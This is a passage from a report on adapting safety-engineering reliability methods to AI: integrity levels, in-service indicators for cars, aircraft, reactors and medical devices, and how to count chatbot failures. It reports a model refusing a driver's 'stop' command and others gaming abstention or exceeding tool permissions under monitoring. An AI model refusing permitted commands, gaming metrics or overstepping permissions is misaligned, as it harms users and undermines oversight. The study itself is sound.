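The proposal works better if each use of a model gets its own level, since one model can serve both trivial and dangerous uses. Severity would probably be the best basis for these levels, because developers of a general-purpose assistant can't predict how often each situation will occur. Controllability is also a doubtful basis, since users have little reason to question a fluent wrong answer. Koopman and Widen see a similar difficulty with driverless cars. Rating by severity would be expensive, however, because every use that could kill someone would need the highest level, even if a death were very unlikely.

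A company could also assign a SIL to a simple check outside the model, such as a program that blocks any payment above a fixed sum. Engineers can define that program's failures exactly and test it thoroughly. The check has to be independent of the model, and a second language model might not be, because it could make the same mistakes as the first.

### The "proven in use" argument

IEC 61508 gives some credit for a good service record through its "proven in use" argument, which is the closest the standard comes to a rating based on performance. Engineers can rely on a component that wasn't developed to the standard if it has worked well enough for long enough elsewhere. According to the text reprinted by the Bureau of Indian Standards, software built to SIL 1 might be shown to achieve SIL 2 after running successfully for a long time in many applications.

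For its service record to count as evidence, software needs an unchanged specification, at least a year of service, use in different applications, a known demand profile and no safety-related failures. Engineers can pool records from several sites only if the software version is identical to the one they plan to use, the operational profiles are similar, and there is an effective system for reporting failures. Even then, a service record is rarely enough on its own.

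The amount of use required follows the 3/p rule, with p set at the strict end of each level's band. For 95% confidence, a function that acts on demand needs 300 failure-free demands for SIL 1, where p is 1%, and ten times as many for each higher level, up to 300,000 for SIL 4. A continuous function needs 3 million failure-free hours for SIL 1 and 3 billion for SIL 4. The chatbot with 2% wrong answers is within the SIL 1 band for on-demand functions, but it would have only about a 0.2% chance of getting 300 answers right in a row.

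Operating history doesn't count as evidence for a function that never had to act. For example, years of trouble-free running don't show that a routine for detecting hardware faults works if no fault ever occurred.

The standard's worked example shows how cautious engineers should be when they count past runs as evidence. A program has run at least 7.5 million times at several sites, but they count only one run in a hundred as meeting the statistical conditions, which leaves 75,000. They estimate that 4,000 test runs would cover everything the program does. The chance that the 75,000 runs missed anything it does is then about 3 in 100,000. Nobody could make a similar estimate for a language model, because there is no finite list of the things it might have to do.

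Model updates undermine the argument further. A service with a thousand graded answers a day could collect the 30,000 demands needed for SIL 3 in a month, if every answer were right. But a new model version resets the count, and a service that changes its model more than once a year never completes the required year. A company that rents its model may not even know which version gave an answer. The discounting method of Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues reduces the weight of old evidence instead of discarding it, but even there a change of season removed most of the evidence's value.

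A developer could freeze a model to build up a record, but that would leave known faults in place. The rule therefore does not suit a product that improves through frequent changes very well.

### Functions that fail when nothing is broken

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, meaning unintended behaviour. Koopman and Widen point out that this assumes a system will be safe if it does exactly what its designers intended. The cruise control on the motorway exit is a counterexample, because every part of it may be working properly.

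ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers such cases under the name "safety of the intended functionality". A functional insufficiency is a gap in the specification or a technical limit, such as the range of a sensor. A triggering condition is a circumstance that makes the insufficiency dangerous, such as a tight bend. Engineers look for hazardous scenarios that nobody has thought of until they judge the remaining risk to be reasonable. Koopman and Widen describe a self-driving taxi that was following an articulated bus, tracked its front half, ignored its back half and drove into it.

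The ISO 21448 approach suits language models better than a table of hardware failure rates, since their wrong answers seldom come from a broken part. But it depends on developers writing a complete enough specification before release, which is much harder for an assistant that people may ask about anything.

Koopman and Widen add that limiting a safety claim to certain conditions is not enough if nobody enforces them. A pilot can decide not to fly into a storm, but a driverless car has to detect for itself that it has left its operational envelope and then respond safely. A medical chatbot has to do much the same when it receives a question outside its remit.

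ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), a specification for AI in road vehicles, briefly covers "value alignment", meaning that the system behaves in line with human values and intentions. Its suggested methods include adversarial testing, ethical frameworks, robustness tests and writing down the values the system should follow. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026) examines how well these methods work for language models that control a car. Writing down values, for example, usually means giving the model instructions in plain language, and nobody has shown that to be dependable enough for a safety-critical function.

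### Language models inside vehicles

Feakins and colleagues tested Talk2Drive, an open-source system in which one program transcribes the driver's speech and a language model turns the text into a command for the car. They spoke 30 commands to each of four models in highway, intersection and car park scenarios.

Three of the models took between 1.8 and 3.7 seconds on average from speech to command. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 86 metres in the 3.1 seconds that GPT-5.2 took. Gemini 3 Flash Preview, which reasons at length before it answers, took 105 seconds in the worst case, during which a car at that speed would travel nearly three kilometres.

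When the driver said "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo replied that it could not assist. In another case, the speech program produced no text for an instruction to slow down and move right, and Claude Opus 4.5 chose to change lanes to the left. The driver would have been in danger even though no component had broken down in the ordinary sense.

The models chose the same command as a simple keyword rule in 57% to 70% of cases. This agreement is a poor measure of correctness, since the rule answered "Please speed up" with a lane change. The oldest model refused to stop, and the other three obeyed. Feakins and colleagues present their results as proof that such failures can happen, and 30 commands are too few to show how often they do. Newer or smaller models may well respond faster.

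Their more lasting finding is that they could not complete the safety case with the methods in ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800. They tried to argue that neither slow responses nor misaligned behaviour would make the system steer too late, but could not complete either part of the argument. A carmaker normally controls how its suppliers develop a safety-critical part, from the training data to the final tests. It has little say over how an AI company trains a general-purpose model, and limited access to the technical details. The carmaker therefore has to rely more on its choice of model and on monitoring while the car is running, but Feakins and colleagues find it unclear how such a safety monitor would work.

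## How cars, aircraft, reactors and medical devices are monitored in service

An integrity level sets a target before a product exists. Once the product is in use, regulators ask for figures on how it performs, which differ by industry. US aviation rules base permission to fly far from an airport partly on how often engines stop in flight. The US nuclear regulator converts reactor operators' figures into colour ratings and publishes them every quarter. These two schemes are the closest existing models of a live reliability rating. The rules for automated driving are newer and mostly produce reports of single events, while monitoring of medical AI is still patchy.

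### Safety cases and their indicators

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, describe it as a tree. The top claim is that the whole system is acceptably safe. Engineers break this into narrower claims until evidence, such as a test result, directly supports each one. If a claim near the bottom turns out to be false, other protections may still prevent an accident.

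The evidence in a safety case can go out of date when the software or the roads change. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, therefore requires safety performance indicators. Each indicator is a measured quantity with a threshold, tied to one claim in the safety case. If the quantity breaches the threshold, that is evidence against the claim.

A safety case might claim that a driverless car detects pedestrians at crosswalks in time to stop. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (Schubert, Loba and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to show why indicators are hard to choose. The most useful indicator would be the probability that the car misses a pedestrian, but the car can't count the pedestrians it misses. Engineers have to use substitutes, such as the vision model's uncertainty about a scene, or conditions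 that affect how well the car detects pedestrians, such as weather, time of day and speed. They have to choose these early, because the car needs sensors and software interfaces that can supply the figures.

Late detections could be another substitute. Suppose engineers count every pedestrian whom the car first detects when it is already too close to brake gently, and the safety case allows two of these per 10,000 crosswalk encounters. In one week the fleet has 19 late detections in 50,000 encounters, where the threshold is 10. If the true rate were exactly at the threshold, 19 or more would occur by chance in fewer than 1% of weeks, so the engineers have good reason to doubt the safety case's claim. A smaller fleet with two late detections in 5,000 encounters would have a slightly higher measured rate, but at the threshold rate, two or more would occur by chance in about a quarter of weeks.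 Ratiu and colleagues treat every breach as showing that the claim is false, which is reasonable only if the threshold already allows for chance.

A figure within the threshold doesn't prove the claim either, because the car in this example could miss a pedestrian completely without recording a late detection.

UL 4600 distinguishes lagging indicators, which count harm that has already happened, from leading indicators, such as an unexpected activation of a backup system, which are meant to warn of it. The standard does not allow a company to rely on lagging indicators alone. It also requires the company to record which configuration of the product each figure came from, so that engineers don't credit a new version with an old version's results.

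After a breach, the company looks for the cause and decides how to respond. Ratiu and colleagues list responses ranging from slowing the cars down to keeping them out of certain areas or grounding the whole fleet. The company may also have to change the software, the safety case or the indicators. Ratiu and colleagues suggest checking the indicators too. If an accident happens and no lower-level indicator gave warning, the set of indicators was inadequate. They admit that a response could come too late to prevent harm, however good the indicators are.

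There is some evidence that leading indicators can pick out dangerous driving. The European Commission tested two of them on recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2, a large study of ordinary American drivers. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle regulation, distance to the vehicle in front scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, and time left before a collision scored 0.832, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. A score of 0.883 means that a randomly chosen crash had about an 88% chance of looking more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving. But crashes are so rare that most alarms from either measure would probably be false, and the data came from human drivers, who may drive differently from a driverless car.

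### Reporting rules for automated driving

On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulation adopted two sets of rules for automated driving systems that are meant to carry out the whole driving task. Manufacturers will need an audited safety management system, a safety case, a data recorder in each vehicle and continuous monitoring after release. Japan's representative told the forum that the rules rely more on these measures than on strict pass/fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026).

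The January 2026 draft of the global regulation on automated driving systems required manufacturers to report "critical and significant occurrences", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). An annex sorts reportable events by type of report, and the draft guidance adds reporting templates and thresholds for critical occurrences. One reportable event is a failure to meet the regulation's performance requirements. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) records a proposal during drafting to remove "collision" as an example of such a failure. A car that another driver hits from behind may have met those requirements, but the collision may still be worth reporting.

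Governments were still arguing over these definitions in October 2026. Britain called the definition of a critical occurrence logically inconsistent and found undefined units in the reporting rules. The European Commission proposed objective criteria for each class, including thresholds for how much a vehicle's speed changes in a collision. It also wants an explicit link from reported findings to corrective action and a review of the vehicle's approval. Without that link, regulators might have no set procedure for acting on a bad figure.

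The rules also have limited legal force so far. One of the two texts, draft UN Regulation 185, can't take effect before the end of January 2027. The United Nations (2026) formally notified countries of it on 30 July 2026, and it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had given an earlier expected start date, about a month after the vote. The other text is a global technical regulation, which binds companies only where a country writes it into national law. The United States takes part in the agreement behind this second text, according to *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance and plans to take comments on it until July 2027.

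European Union rules already specify what data manufacturers must send about vehicles in use to the authority that approved those vehicles. In the United States, a standing order from NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. An amendment that took effect in June 2025 extended the deadline for reporting the most serious crashes, such as those involving a death or a pedestrian, from one day to five. Companies report less serious crashes of driverless cars monthly.

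NHTSA's crash reports help identify problems but do not give crash rates, partly because they don't include the miles driven. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that early reports may be incomplete or unverified, that several companies may report the same crash, and that some companies learn more than others about what happened.

Researchers can calculate a crash rate if a company discloses its mileage. In 2025, Waymo researchers published a comparison covering 56.7 million driverless miles in four US cities up to January of that year. They took Waymo's crashes from reports to NHTSA and used police records and traffic data to estimate human crash rates on similar streets in the same areas. For minor injuries, they also corrected for human crashes not reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes involving a suspected serious injury or a death than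 the human benchmark. This is much stronger evidence than a count of crashes, although the result depends on the benchmark and the researchers worked for the company. It is weak evidence about deaths alone, because the mileage was only about a fifth of the 275 million death-free miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated were needed.

### Whether four test fleets improved

Regulators and customers may care as much about whether a system is improving as about its current rate. Pan and colleagues tested for improvement using the California disengagement records introduced earlier, which cover 479 exits from autonomous mode at four companies over two years.

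For each company, they fitted a curve to the monthly counts:

expected disengagements in month t = miles driven in month t × e^(α + βt)

Here α sets the starting rate per mile and β sets the trend. If β is negative, the company's cars disengage less often per mile over time. The initial assumption is that the counts follow a Poisson distribution, the usual one for counts of independent events, in which the variance equals the average. If the expected number of disengagements in a month is ten, for instance, the actual count would typically vary by about three either way.

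Waymo's estimated β was −0.021, so its disengagement rate fell by about 2.1% a month, or 22% a year. The estimate was almost twice its standard error of 0.011 under the Poisson assumption, which looked like weak evidence of progress.

But Waymo's counts varied more from month to month than they would under a Poisson distribution. Pan and colleagues measured the excess with a ratio, φ, which is close to 1 for Poisson counts. Waymo's φ was 2.03, so the variance was about twice what it would be under a Poisson model. They corrected for this by multiplying the standard error by the square root of φ, which raised it from 0.011 to 0.016. The fall was then only about 1.3 times its standard error, and chance could easily produce a trend of that size in a fleet that wasn't improving.

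The table gives the monthly change in each company's disengagement rate. The 95% intervals follow from the corrected standard errors.

| Company | φ | Monthly change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 2.03 | −2.1% | −5.1% to +1.0% |
| Cruise | 1.09 | −7.0% | −9.1% to −4.7% |
| Pony AI | 2.99 | −13.6% | −20.4% to −6.2% |
| Zoox | 1.12 | +0.8% | −3.6% to +5.5% |

Cruise and Pony AI improved by more than chance can easily explain. Pony AI's counts were even more erratic than Waymo's, but its decline was steep enough to remain clear after the correction. Zoox showed no trend, though it drove so few miles that the analysis could have missed one. Pan and colleagues recommend continuing to monitor Waymo rather than announcing that it has improved.

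Waymo's cars still had the lowest disengagement rate of the four, so the result does not mean that they were worse. A published rating that rewarded improvement would have ranked Pony AI first, even though its cars disengaged almost three times as often per mile as Waymo's over the whole period.

The correction widens the margin of error but doesn't explain why the counts varied so much. A company may have changed its routes or its mix of vehicles, or bad months may have come in clusters. An earlier analysis followed individual vehicles, which can show differences that monthly totals don't show, and it also found improvement at some companies. Neither analysis covers crashes. Pan and colleagues warn against adding crashes to disengagements without a model of each event's severity, because the common, mild events would outweigh the rare, serious ones.

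### Engine shutdowns and long flights

A twin-engine airliner that loses one engine can fly safely to an airport on the other. US rules normally keep such aircraft within 60 minutes of a suitable airport, measured at their one-engine speed. An airline that wants to fly a more direct route across an ocean needs approval for extended operations (ETOPS), which sets a longer limit, such as 120 or 180 minutes.

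The main reliability figure is the number of in-flight engine shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours, averaged over the past 12 months. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) counts a shutdown even when the crew switches an engine off as a precaution, or when the engine restarts and runs normally for the rest of the flight, so airlines have little room to argue that a particular shutdown shouldn't count.

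Two groups of companies watch the rate. Aircraft and engine makers report to the FAA on the whole world fleet, normally every month, and an airline tracks the engines in its own ETOPS fleet. Sections 21.4 and 121.374 of the US aviation regulations set these limits:

| Longest diversion | World fleet, shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours | One airline's fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 0.05 at first, then 0.02 | 0.05 |
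| 180 minutes | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| More than 180 minutes | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The stricter world-fleet limit for 120 minutes applies once airlines have made the required fixes to the aircraft. An airline that exceeds its limit must review its whole operation for common causes and systematic errors and send the FAA a report within 30 days.

This scheme controls the risk of losing both engines far from land by counting single-engine shutdowns, because double failures are too rare for their rate to be measured directly. At 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours, the chance that either engine stops during an eight-hour flight is about 3 in 10,000. The chance that the other one then stops during a three-hour diversion is about 6 in 100,000. If the two failures are independent, both would happen on about 2 in 100 million flights.

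The calculation fails if one cause can stop both engines, such as contaminated fuel or a mechanic who makes the same mistake on each. The FAA therefore requires a search for common causes as well as a lower rate. Butler and Finelli showed that the same difficulty limits software testing. Engines, however, are physically separate, and airlines can have different people service each one.

Small fleets also produce noisy shutdown rates. An airline with five twin-engine aircraft, each flying 4,000 hours a year, accumulates 40,000 engine hours. One shutdown that year gives a rate of 0.025 per 1,000 engine hours, which is above the limit for the longest diversions, and no shutdowns gives a rate of zero. Automatically withdrawing the airline's approval would therefore make little sense. A review makes some work for the airline but allows for bad luck.

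Initial approval also draws on past use. On one route, an aircraft and engine combination must first accumulate at least 250,000 engine hours worldwide, enough for about five shutdowns at a rate of 0.02 per 1,000 engine hours. A manufacturer can instead seek approval for a new aircraft from the start, but must then provide much more testing and design evidence. Bishop and colleagues' work on staged release describes a similar trade-off, in which stronger evidence before release justifies more use afterwards.

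### Coloured indicators for reactors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) introduced its Reactor Oversight Process in 2000. Every quarter, plant operators submit figures on matters such as unplanned shutdowns, the condition of safety equipment and radiation exposure. The NRC compares each figure with fixed thresholds, rates it green, white, yellow or red, from best to worst, and publishes the ratings for each reactor.

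One indicator counts unplanned scrams, which are rapid shutdowns of the nuclear reaction. Its exposure is "critical hours", the time during which the reactor sustains a chain reaction:

indicator = unplanned scrams in the last four quarters × 7,000 / critical hours

The 7,000 hours represent a typical year, in which a reactor runs about 80% of the time. A value of up to 3 is green, above 3 is white, above 6 is yellow and above 25 is red. A reactor with two scrams in 8,200 critical hours scores 1.7 and is green; with four, it would score 3.4 and be white. If a reactor has run for fewer than 2,400 critical hours in the four quarters, the NRC gives the indicator no colour, because one scram could distort the score. A rating of AI systems would also need a minimum amount of use before a product received a score.

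The NRC based the threshold between green and white on the industry's past performance, so a white result means that a reactor is unusual but not necessarily dangerous. It based the yellow and red thresholds on estimates of how much a problem raises the risk of damage to the reactor core.

The colours also determine what the NRC does next. A plant with only green results gets the standard programme of inspections. A white result usually brings an extra inspection to check that the operator has found and fixed the cause. After several poor results, the NRC widens its inspections and involves more senior officials. It does not allow a plant to operate if it judges the plant's overall performance unacceptable. The operator and the public know in advance roughly how the NRC will respond to each result.

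Operators supply the data themselves, so the NRC checks their figures and rates its own inspection findings on the same colour scale. The indicators and findings both count in the overall assessment. Inspections are necessary because the indicators cover only part of what can go wrong. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had corroded a large cavity in the reactor vessel's steel lid, leaving only a thin stainless steel lining to hold back the pressure. The published indicators gave no warning because the leak was small enough to stay within the plant's permitted limits.

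An indicator may also affect the behaviour it measures. The scram figure includes shutdowns that operators start by hand, which could make an operator who is in doubt hesitate to shut the reactor down. Excluding manual shutdowns would remove that pressure but hide some real problems. An AI company would face a similar choice if its rating counted every time the system refused a request or passed it to a person.

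### Medical devices

US makers of medical devices must normally report to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 30 days of learning that a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. They must also report a malfunction within 30 days if it would be likely to cause such harm if it happened again. The deadline is five working days if the problem needs urgent action to protect the public. Hospitals have reporting duties too, and the FDA puts many reports in a public database.

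Like the crash reports, these counts cannbe converted into failure rates, because the database does not show how many patients a device treated. A doctor also has to suspect the device before anyone files a report, which works fairly well for a pump that stops. But an AI tool that misses a small tumour on a scan may contribute to a death years later without anybody making the connection.

The FDA also encourages manufacturers of software used as a medical device to monitor real-world performance with statistically valid methods. This is mostly advice, and manufacturers have no general duty to publish an error rate. In September 2025 the agency was still asking the public how companies should measure the performance of AI devices in use. It lets manufacturers seek advance approval for specified changes to an AI device if they describe how they will test each one. This avoids a new application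 for every planned update, but it doesn't detect changes in patients or scanners.

Few companies seem to have filled the gap voluntarily. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li et al., 2025) cites a review which found that only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the FDA included a plan for surveillance after release. The true share could be higher, since a manufacturer may have a plan it hasn't published, but the figure suggests that buyers usually can't find out whether or how a manufacturer monitors its product.

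Dolin and colleagues describe the monitoring that does happen as manual and sporadic, with clinicians checking average performance. An average can hide serious harm to a small group. Suppose a tool is right for 95% of 10,000 patients, and its accuracy then falls to 80% for the 1,000 whose hospital has bought a new scanner. Overall accuracy falls only to 93.5%, although the tool now makes four times as many errors at that hospital.

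The main obstacle is the shortage of correct answers to compare with the tool's output. A biopsy may show whether the tool was right, but doctors don't order biopsies for patients whose scans look normal, and other outcomes take months or years to appear. Dolin and colleagues discuss only tools that make predictions, such as a diagnosis or a risk score, and exclude language models. They consider monitoring unsolved even for these simpler systems.

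### What carries over to general-purpose AI

Monitoring works best for aircraft engines and reactors. For both, the exposure is known, the equipment has a limited task, failures are easy to see and an identifiable operator has to report them. Other systems meet these conditions less well:

| System | Exposure | Task | Visibility of failures | Main duty to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft engine | Engine hours | Provide thrust | Immediate | Airline and makers |
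| Reactor | Critical hours | Produce power safely | Usually immediate | Plant operator |
| Driverless car | Miles | Drive in permitted areas | Crashes obvious, near misses less so | Manufacturer or operator |
| Diagnostic AI | Patients or scans, often unpublished | Usually one diagnosis | Often months later | Manufacturer, and hospitals for some harm |
| General-purpose assistant | Requests, often unpublished | Almost anything in text | Often never | Depends on the law and the use |

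Exposure is the easiest of the four to carry over to AI. A company that runs a model on its own servers can count every request, which is simpler than collecting mileage from a fleet. For AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, Pan and colleagues propose counting tool calls or hours spent on tasks. They would record each failure with the versions of the model, its documents, its memory and its permission rules, so that analysts could tell whether a change helped. They know of no public field dataset that contains all this. Models that anyone can download are harder to cover, because their developers can't see how much people use them.

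A bigger difficulty is that a general-purpose assistant does many different tasks. An engine has one job, so a shutdown means much the same thing on every flight. A single error rate for an assistant would combine trivial errors with dangerous ones and would change with the mix of requests. The approach works better for a single use, such as T-Tech's referral questions. A company could publish a separate figure for each use, as the NRC does for different aspects of a reactor's safety, though it would have to leave out uses it doesn't know about.

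The most serious obstacle is probably that errors are hard to notice, because wrong answers often look right. Medical AI already has this problem, even though its task is narrower and its users are trained.

The aviation approach may still work for some actions by AI agents. An independent program could check every tool call and block those that exceed the agent's permissions. Each blocked call would be a visible event, like the shutdown of one engine. If an agent makes a million calls a day and attempts a forbidden action once in 10,000, the company running it would see about a hundred attempts daily. If the program misses one attempt in a thousand, a forbidden action would get through about once every ten days. The company could notice a rise in attempts within a day, long before enough forbidden actions had got through to measure their rate. Pan and colleagues also recommend measuring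 the share of unsafe actions that such controls stop before those actions have any outside effect.

As with engines, the calculation assumes that the two protections fail independently, which is more plausible if the checker is a fixed rule than if it is a second language model. The method also doesn't help with mistaken actions that are permitted, such as paying an allowed amount to the wrong supplier.

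It is also unclear who would report. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that reporting schemes in other fields variously require or permit reports from manufacturers, companies, practitioners, users or anyone affected. With AI, the useful information is often split between organizations. A bank may learn from complaints which of its AI assistant's answers were wrong, while the model's supplier may know that it changed the model the day before. Neither can easily see whether the same fault has appeared at other banks. Aviation deals with this by having airlines investigate their own engine shutdowns while manufacturers report on the world fleet. The nearest equivalent for AI would be for banks to report errors to the model's supplier, which would publish combined figures and the number of requests they cover.

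## What counts as a failure when outputs are open-ended

Banks could pool their error reports only if they agreed on what counts as an error. Weather forecasters have little trouble identifying errors because they can compare a hurricane forecast with the storm's actual path a few days later. People who grade a chatbot's written answers often have no such record to check against, so the failure rate they report depends heavily on what they choose to count as a failure.

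### How forecasters grade a hurricane forecast

Every six hours, the US National Hurricane Center predicts where a storm's centre will be at set times up to five days ahead. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, define the track error as the distance between the predicted position and the storm's position in the "best track", a record that analysts compile afterwards. They also calculate skill, the percentage by which a forecast improves on a simple baseline:

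skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

The baseline is a statistical model that uses the storm's current motion and the behaviour of past storms but no information about the current atmosphere. Its errors show roughly how hard a season's storms were to predict. In 2025 the agency's 12-hour Atlantic forecasts missed by 20 nautical miles on average and had a skill of 52%, so the baseline missed by about 42.

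With rules like these, analysts can rank AI models while the season is still under way. *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (Local 10, 2026), from a Florida television station, reports that up to 6 September, Google DeepMind's model had the lowest average track error in a comparison that left out the European models. At five days, it beat the agency's own forecasts by as much as 30%. A week after Hurricane Isaias struck Florida on 9 October, Lowry (2026) published a preliminary ranking for that storm in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*. DeepMind's models came first, followed by two other AI systems. The traditional physics-based models came last, having predicted landfall at least a day too late. Google DeepMind (2026) also expresses progress in days, reporting that its three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier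 models' two-day ones.

The choice of measure affects the ranking here too. DeepMind's model had the smallest track error for Hurricane Lowell in September, but its predictions shifted more than the agency's, and someone planning an evacuation may prefer a steadier forecast. The model was only about as accurate as the official forecasts on storm strength. The best track also involves some judgement, because analysts smooth out small wobbles in the storm's path. Still, anyone who disagrees with a ranking can recalculate it from the same record.

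### What free text lacks

Nobody can fully specify a good answer to "What should I take for back pain?" Many answers would be acceptable, so a grader can't simply measure how far a response is from a single correct answer. As with diagnostic AI, the grader may also learn the truth late or never. The same sentence can also be harmless to a doctor but dangerous to a frightened patient.

Actions are also hard to grade. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an AI agent may reach the right result through unsafe steps, or produce something that looks acceptable but breaks an unwritten rule.

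Grading becomes easier when the language is narrow and its consequences are well known. *Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (2026) tests language models on air traffic control, where a pilot repeats each instruction so that the controller can catch mistakes. The test has 1,000 such repetitions, of which 300 are correct and the rest contain errors classed as high, critical or extreme risk. In a related task, five controllers labelled the actions that each instruction called for. Their agreement was 0.82 on the kappa statistic, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Controllers use standard phrases and know what an aircraft will do if the pilot gets one wrong, advantages that people grading health advice don't have.

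### One medical answer and its failure rates

Suppose a man who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks a chatbot what he can take for back pain. The reply makes 20 factual claims. One gives the wrong launch year for ibuprofen. Another puts the maximum daily adult dose of paracetamol at 6 grams, when the usual limit is 4. The reply also lists ibuprofen as an option without mentioning that it can cause serious bleeding in people who take warfarin.

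Two of the 20 claims are false, a failure rate of 10%. The rate is 5% if only false claims that could affect someone's health count as failures. The missing warning may be the most dangerous fault, but neither rate includes it, because both count only claims the chatbot made. If the unit is the whole answer, the chatbot has failed once in one attempt under all three definitions.

Whether it misled the man is a separate matter. If his pharmacist has already told him to avoid ibuprofen and the paracetamol packet states the right dose, he may ignore both mistakes, but another patient might act on them.

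The table extends the example to an invented batch of 200 conversations, each with five answers of 20 claims.

| What counts as a failure | Per claim | Per answer | Per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any false claim | 1% (200 of 20,000) | 15% (150 of 1,000) | 45% (90 of 200) |
| A false claim that matters | 0.2% (40) | 4% (40) | 16% (32) |
| A harmful omission | No claim to count | 5% (50) | 20% (40) |
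| A user misled about something that matters | Does not apply | Hard to assign to one answer | 7.5% (15) |

The chatbot's failure rate in the table ranges from 0.2% to 45%, depending on what counts as a failure, and every figure is correct. To look good, a company could advertise 99.8% reliability, while a critic could reply that nearly half of all conversations contain a falsehood.

Error rates are also hard to convert from one unit to another. If each claim independently had a 1% chance of being false, 18% of answers and 63% of conversations would contain at least one false claim. The figures in the table are lower because the errors cluster, as they would if a single misunderstanding led to several false statements.

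A developer can lower the error rate per claim by adding obvious truths to every answer, which makes no one safer. Doubling the number of claims this way would halve the rate. An error rate per answer penalizes long, thorough answers, because they have more chances to include something false. For a medical chatbot, the share of conversations that leave someone with a dangerous false belief is probably closest to what patients care about, but it is also the hardest to measure, because a grader has to find out what the patient believed afterwards.

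Graders can count omissions if they decide beforehand what a good answer must contain. HealthBench, a set of test conversations for medical AI, includes such criteria, and physicians have marked whether sample answers meet them. Graders can then count failures by criterion. This works for a fixed test, but nobody can write criteria in advance for every question that live users will ask.

### Refusals, lucky answers and misread questions

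A chatbot can avoid making false claims by refusing every question, so its measured failure rate depends on whether unnecessary refusals count as failures. Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000 health questions, answers 800 and refuses 200, and 24 of its answers are harmful. It fails on 3% of the questions it answers. If experts judge 150 of the refusals unnecessary and count those as failures too, it fails on 17.4% of all questions.

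The other 50 refusals were justified, perhaps because the question needed a physical examination. Pan and colleagues count it as a success when a system detects that its reasoning is incomplete and abstains or passes the case to a person. This seems right, but someone has to check that the abstention was justified, or a developer could improve the score by making the system abstain more often. *ROUNDS* (2026), a test of AI diagnosis, reports models' abstention rate separately from their accuracy on the cases they answer.

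A model can reach a right answer through invalid reasoning. The chatbot might correctly tell the man on warfarin to avoid ibuprofen, but give the false reason that ibuprofen is an antibiotic. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure of reasoning, and there is a good case for doing so, since the same mistake could produce bad advice for another patient. But they also note that a model's written reasoning may not reflect the process that produced its answer, so someone grading the reasoning may be grading text that had little to do with the result. It is probably better to report such cases separately from wrong answers.

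The exception is when the procedure is itself a requirement. Rabanser and colleagues describe an airline's agent that changes a booking without checking the caller's identity. The caller is the account holder, so nobody is harmed, but an impostor who guessed the booking reference could have had the booking changed too. Counting only harmful outcomes would miss this failure.

A chatbot can also give a correct answer to the wrong question. If a mother asks how much paracetamol to give her daughter and the reply gives the correct adult dose, every claim in it may be true, and a grader who checks them one by one would pass it. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) is strict about ambiguous requests to agents. In one example, a user asks the agent to forward "Alice's Q3 Plan email", and two messages fit the description. Forwarding either one without asking counts as a failure, even if the guess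 is right. That is sensible for email, because a sent message can't be taken back, but asking for clarification before every harmless answer would be tiresome.

### Grading by experts and by users

Experts are the usual standard for medical and legal answers, but they are slow and expensive, and they disagree. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) reviews studies of judge models, language models that grade other systems' outputs. On complex tasks such as diagnosis and safety, agreement between physicians scored between 0.57 and 0.73. Judge models agreed with physicians almost as well, at 0.47 to 0.71.

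In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a panel of judge models agreed with the original expert panels more closely than a second group of human experts did. For scores on the main diagnosis, the correlation with the original panels was 0.68 for the models and 0.40 for the second group. That group rescored only 30 cases, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but a chatbot's "true" failure rate evidently depends on which experts grade it.

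A fixed rule, such as a majority vote among five experts, gives a definite failure rate but does not remove the experts' disagreement. The choice of rule can also change how good a judge model seems. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) describes a judge model that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51%.

Users' ratings are easy to collect and come from real use. But most users don't leave one, and those who do may be unusually pleased or annoyed. Users also tend to ask about things they don't know, which makes it hard for them to spot errors in a fluent answer, and they may rate an answer highly for being agreeable.

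Rabanser and colleagues describe a man who asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot told him he could claim the discount after buying his ticket, so he paid full fare to attend a funeral. He learned that the answer was wrong only when the airline refused the refund. If the chatbot had asked him to rate its answer, he would probably have rated it highly. A tribunal in British Columbia later ordered the airline to pay damages.

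Users' later behavior may be more informative than what they say, but it can be ambiguous. Some of the T-Tech customers who got in touch again within 48 hours may have received a bad answer, while others may have had a new question.

### How accurate judge models are

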